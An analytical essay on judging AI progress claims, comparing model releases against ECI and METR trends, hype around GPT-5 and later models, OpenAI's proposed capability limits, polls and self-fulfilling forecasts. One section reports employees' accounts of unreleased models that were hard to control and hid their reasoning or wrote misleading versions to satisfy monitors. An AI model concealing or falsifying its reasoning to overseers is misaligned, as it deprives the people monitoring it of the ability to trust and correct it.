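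Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Timing equal amounts of progress would test whether it is compounding. In the 12 months to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace. The same amount of further progress will take until about October 2027 if the pace has settled at twice the old one, but only until about April 2027 if AI doubles the pace again. The comparison would need the same index throughout, results from internal models, and an account of how much extra computing power Anthropic used. A second doubling without a surge in spending would be much better evidence of runaway acceleration than the first, which a one-time improvement in methods could explain.

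## How claims shape what people expect of the next model

Most people will judge whether AI progress is still speeding up by the next model they can use, and their judgment will depend partly on what they were led to expect. If they were promised superintelligence, a model that is a normal step forward can disappoint them.

### From a statement to an expectation

Wang's post in November shows how a claim can get stronger as it spreads. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" but gave no date. Common Dreams reported that he had warned of an approaching "technological point of no return" and that he and other developers say superintelligence is imminent. Someone who read only the news report might expect a great deal from Meta's next model, although Wang had based his argument on a proof found with a competitor's model.

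Charts can also shape expectations. Lee thinks METR's chart of task lengths, especially its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating in early 2026. That estimate was twice the one for the previous leader, released two months earlier. METR's page showed the width of the estimate's interval only when readers hovered over the point, so a screenshot could easily leave it out. When METR published its 16-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, people on X began to ask whether AI was "taking off", according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR had cautioned that measurements at that level were noisy.

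When a company releases a model, people compare it with what the company promised. They could also compare it with the previous model or the long-run trend, and may reach a different verdict. If the model falls short of the promise, that is evidence about the judgement of the person who made the promise, but it is evidence that progress has slowed only if the model also falls short of the trend.

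### GPT-5, August 2025

Altman raised expectations for GPT-5 before OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that the model had perfectly answered a question he didn't quite understand, and that he felt useless next to it. The day before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*. At the launch he compared using GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject.

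Many users were unhappy with the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model whose friendly manner they liked, and brought it back for paying customers within days. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between GPT-5's fast and slow versions made the answers worse, as Altman admitted. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and other commentators asked whether progress in AI had stalled.

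GPT-5's test results were ordinary. Epoch AI put it at 150.0 on the ECI, compared with 147.5 for o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The 2.5-point gain was close to the gain expected from the trend. METR's original estimates of the 50 percent time horizon were 92 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5.

GPT-5's name made the improvement look smaller than it was. The model scored about 24 points higher than the original GPT-4, a very large gain, but OpenAI had already released most of the improvement under other names, such as o1 and o3. By June 2025, anyone who paid for the best model could get about nine-tenths of that gain, so people who had used o3-pro noticed little change. People who moved straight from GPT-4o gained about 21 points at once, but many of them cared more about the model's personality than about its ability to solve harder problems.

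Everyday use was also becoming a poor way to notice progress. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cited a report that OpenAI's improvements increasingly didn't matter to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models could already answer most everyday questions, such as which film to watch. The biggest advances were in coding agents, which most people never used. Over the same year, METR's 50 percent time horizon for the best model it had tested rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours and 53 minutes.

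The critics were right that GPT-5 was not an expert in every subject, but those who took this as a sign that progress was stalling were wrong. The best ECI score rose 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5, reaching 155.1 in December 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, which was no slower than before. In May 2026, an OpenAI model also disproved the unit distance conjecture.

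### Two releases that did better

Claude Mythos Preview became famous before Anthropic announced it. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of an Anthropic blog post warning that such models could exploit software faster than defenders could repair it. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave it only to a limited group of organizations. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) noted that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so restricting access was weaker evidence of a sudden leap than many people assumed.

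METR's results for Mythos were more mixed than the online excitement suggested. In February, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it should have reached about 17 hours by April. METR's estimate for Mythos was at least 16 hours, so Mythos could have been exactly on trend. At an 80 percent success rate, the trend implied a rise from 70 minutes to about 97, but METR found 4 hours. Mythos was much more reliable than expected on tasks of a few hours, which the widely shared 50 percent figure didn't show.

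OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a clearer example on the ECI. It scored 169, beating the June record by 6.5 points, about twice the gain the trend predicted. OpenAI again made large claims. Its president, Greg Brockman, said people might eventually see Astra as the start of AGI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Days after the release, OpenAI's finance chief called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026).

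Similar language accompanied an average step in 2025 and an unusually large one in 2026. Two releases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a company's enthusiasm is a poor predictor of the size of the next step. The scores of the models released just before Astra were also a poor guide to what came next. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, both slightly below the June record, but the plateau this might have suggested was ruled out within six weeks.

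### Setting an expectation with numbers

The trend gives a simple starting point. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The expected gain since the last record is therefore:

Expected gain = 14 × (days since the last record / 365)

The formula predicts a gain of just over 2 points in two months. The next table applies it to four models that set records. The scores for Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 come from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*.

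| Model | Score | Days since the last record | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 58 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 169 | 86 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 174 | 67 | 2.6 | 5 |

The ECI formula converts gains of a few points into test scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where Astra scores 60 percent, a model 2.6 points better should score about 66 percent and a model 5 points better about 71 percent. Neither gain would take a system from failing at a kind of work to mastering it.

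Reviews of Claude Fable 5 differed widely depending on what they compared it with. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* compared it with Anthropic's previous model and found a 5.7 percent gain on another combined index for double the price. AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* compared it with the trend and described it as impressive but not unexpected, since it was only a bit above the line. The trend is more useful than the price for forecasting, though price matters to customers. The 5.7 percent gain is also hard to interpret, because the same rise, from about 61.4 to 64.9 points, covered about 9 percent of the remaining distance to 100.

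### How much error and tuning could explain

Fable 5.2 gained about 2.4 points more than the trend predicted. Epoch's 90 percent intervals for recent models extend about 3 points either way. If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.2 are that wide and their errors are independent, the margin for the difference between them is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 9.2 points. Fable 5.2 was therefore probably better than Astra, but measurement error alone could explain why it seemed to beat the trend.

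The two models took many of the same tests, so the errors may not be independent, which could make the difference between the models more certain. But a record-holder is more likely than other models to have been lucky, because luck makes setting a record more likely.

Comparing models released further apart gives a better signal. From Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose by about 11.5 points, compared with the 5.9 predicted from the trend. With the same margin of error of 4.2 points, the true gain was between 7.3 and 15.7, so error probably doesn't explain the whole excess. This pace is about twice the old one and similar to METR's estimate for Anthropic, but it depends on the starting date, and June to November was a favourable period to choose.

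Targeted training could explain part of the five-month gain. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in 2024 was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted and where a computer can check the answers. If a company's training raised its model's performance on a quarter of the ECI's benchmarks by the equivalent of 10 points and left the rest unchanged, the index would rise by roughly 2.5 points. Without those 2.5 points, the gain would be about 9 points, and its margin of error would include the 5.9 points expected from the trend.

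Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that Fable 5.2's lead over Astra varied widely from test to test. Mythos 5.2 in the table is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions.

| Test | Anthropic's model | GPT-6 Astra | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2, coding by agents | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 4.4 points |
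| Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific research by agents | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 6.5 points |
| AutomationBench, business processes | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 10 points |
| RoboDojo, control of a simulated robot | 64.9% (Fable 5.2) | 29.8% | 35.1 points |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat both models on AutomationBench, with 53.9 percent. The robot result is the most relevant to the question of tuning, because Anthropic says Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. If so, the model's abilities extend beyond the tests that companies usually aim for, but only Anthropic knows exactly what was in the training data. OpenAI also caught up quickly. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, had roughly tied Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Two companies reaching the same level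 makes a fluke less likely, though both may tune their models for similar tests.

Users may not notice the gain. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi writes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but is the model to choose for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who tests a new model by asking it for a recipe will therefore learn very little about the pace of progress.

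What to expect of the next record depends on the pace of progress. If the old trend holds, the best score in February 2027, three months after Fable 5.2, should be about 178. If the pace has doubled, it should be about 181. People who expect superintelligence within a year because progress is compounding should expect at least the higher figure. The two predictions differ by less than the margin of error, so one release in February couldn't show which pace is right. By June the predictions would be roughly 182 and 190, far enough apart that a single good measurement could usually distinguish them.

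### Models the public can't use

These expectations apply to released models, which are no longer the most capable that exist. On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be safely released. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, including some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

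Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that a model isn't safe just because the public can't use it, and that it might reduce its pace or show restraint even if this proved costly.

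The article gives no test scores, and worried people may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. But its claim that stronger internal models exist is well supported, because Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude for the Riemann proof. Mills also wrote that internal models have not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field. That contradicts Musk's statement two days earlier that superintelligence had arrived, and the article's sources had little reason to play down what the models can do.

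It is unclear how large the gap is. In August Anthropic described an internal "Model 2", which staff used heavily and the company had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller one than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in November METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Anthropic also had a later model, Model 4, which thezvi considered reasonably close in ability. "Far more powerful" may therefore refer to newer systems, to OpenAI's models, or to a few kinds of work.

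Companies also have reasons to hold a model back. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" risk level in its safety policy. Other models may be experiments or cost too much to run for millions of customers. If companies start to withhold their best models for longer, public scores could level off while internal progress continues at the same pace or faster.

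Unreleased models make claims about superintelligence harder to refute. If the next public model disappoints, a speaker can say that the real breakthrough is still inside the company, and this might be true. Outsiders should then ask for evidence that doesn't require a release, such as a solution to a problem chosen in advance or an assessment by an evaluator with access to the model. If the speaker offers neither, unreleased models shouldn't count in the claim's favour.

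### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI, but with companies agreeing to "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going beyond each threshold.

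Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects the difficulty of monitoring and aligning models to limit progress at first, but thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be. He called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

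Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The post does say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". It uses this to argue for common rules, since a cautious company could otherwise fall behind.

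OpenAI prefers to measure models by perplexity, the text-prediction score in its pretraining record, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A limit based on perplexity alone would miss gains from reasoning, which helped raise the ECI from about 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2 while perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, but it would still need a way to place people on the scale, because a limit "relative to people" means little until someone has measured how far ahead of people a model is.

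If companies adopted such a limit, a model just below the threshold might be evidence only that its developer had obeyed the rules, and a year of small gains would no longer be evidence that the technology had stalled. The proposal also implies that superintelligence may be near, since OpenAI would have little reason to limit it now if the company thought it was decades away.

### What the polls measure

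Many Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but the polls don't measure what people expect of the next model. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, AP-NORC reported that 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast. Only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. The 56-point gap is far larger than the sampling error of a normal national poll, usually 3 or 4 points.

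In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans polled were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data reports this figure in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, which compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one.

"Too fast" is a judgement about what the pace should be, and people could give that answer because they worry about jobs, children's use of chatbots or new data centres, without believing that superintelligence is near. Even someone who thinks the technology has stopped improving could say it if they think companies are adding AI to products too quickly. The survival question asks about something that *could* happen. A person who puts the risk at 1 percent may reasonably be very concerned, so the poll doesn't show that 73 percent of Americans expect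 AI to threaten humanity. The 73 percent also includes people who are only somewhat concerned, along with those who are very concerned.

There is little direct evidence that executives' claims change what people expect from a particular release, and most of it is anecdotal, as with GPT-5. The closest measurement is Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025, in which people who expected human-level machines sooner also expected more from that year's models. The survey doesn't show that anyone got those dates from a chief executive. Its respondents also follow AI much more closely than the public does.

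To test the effect of an executive's claim, researchers could show it to 1,000 randomly chosen people before a major release and show another 1,000 a neutral description of the company. Both groups would then estimate how many of ten specific tasks the new model could do, and rate the model after trying it. If the first group predicted 8 and the second predicted 6, the claim had raised expectations by two tasks. If the first group also rated the model lower than the second group did, the claim had helped to cause the disappointment.

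### Forecasts that alter what they predict

Claims about superintelligence can also affect when it arrives, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. An optimistic forecast attracts money and talented people, which may speed up development, but it also makes regulation seem more urgent. A pessimistic forecast may reduce investment or make people complacent.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The chip industry used it as a baseline for planning, so companies, investors and governments aimed for the same targets. Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. AI trends could work in the same way if companies plan their spending to stay on them. The trend would then be a good guide for as long as investors believed in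 it, and a badly received release could disrupt the trend by making them doubt it.

Forecasts of superintelligence can also prompt responses that make them less likely to come true. Common Dreams reports that in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. After the Axios report, Casar said the public should hear directly from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until next year. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial sale price for the first time that day, though the timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the drop.

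An invented example shows how a forecast can lower its own chance of coming true. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 at 60 percent without a ban and 20 percent with one, and thinks a ban is 25 percent likely. The overall chance is:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

If publishing that forecast alarms Congress enough to make a ban 50 percent likely, the overall chance falls to 40 percent, even though the technology hasn't changed. A forecaster who published only the 50 percent would seem to have misjudged AI, when the error was about politics.

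Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that depend on stated conditions, such as a level of investment or a government policy. In the example, the 60 and 20 percent would remain useful whatever Congress did, and a legislator could see how much difference the forecaster expected a ban to make. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. Three forecasts from people who read one another's work therefore provide less evidence than three independent ones, especially if all of them were revised after the same model came out.
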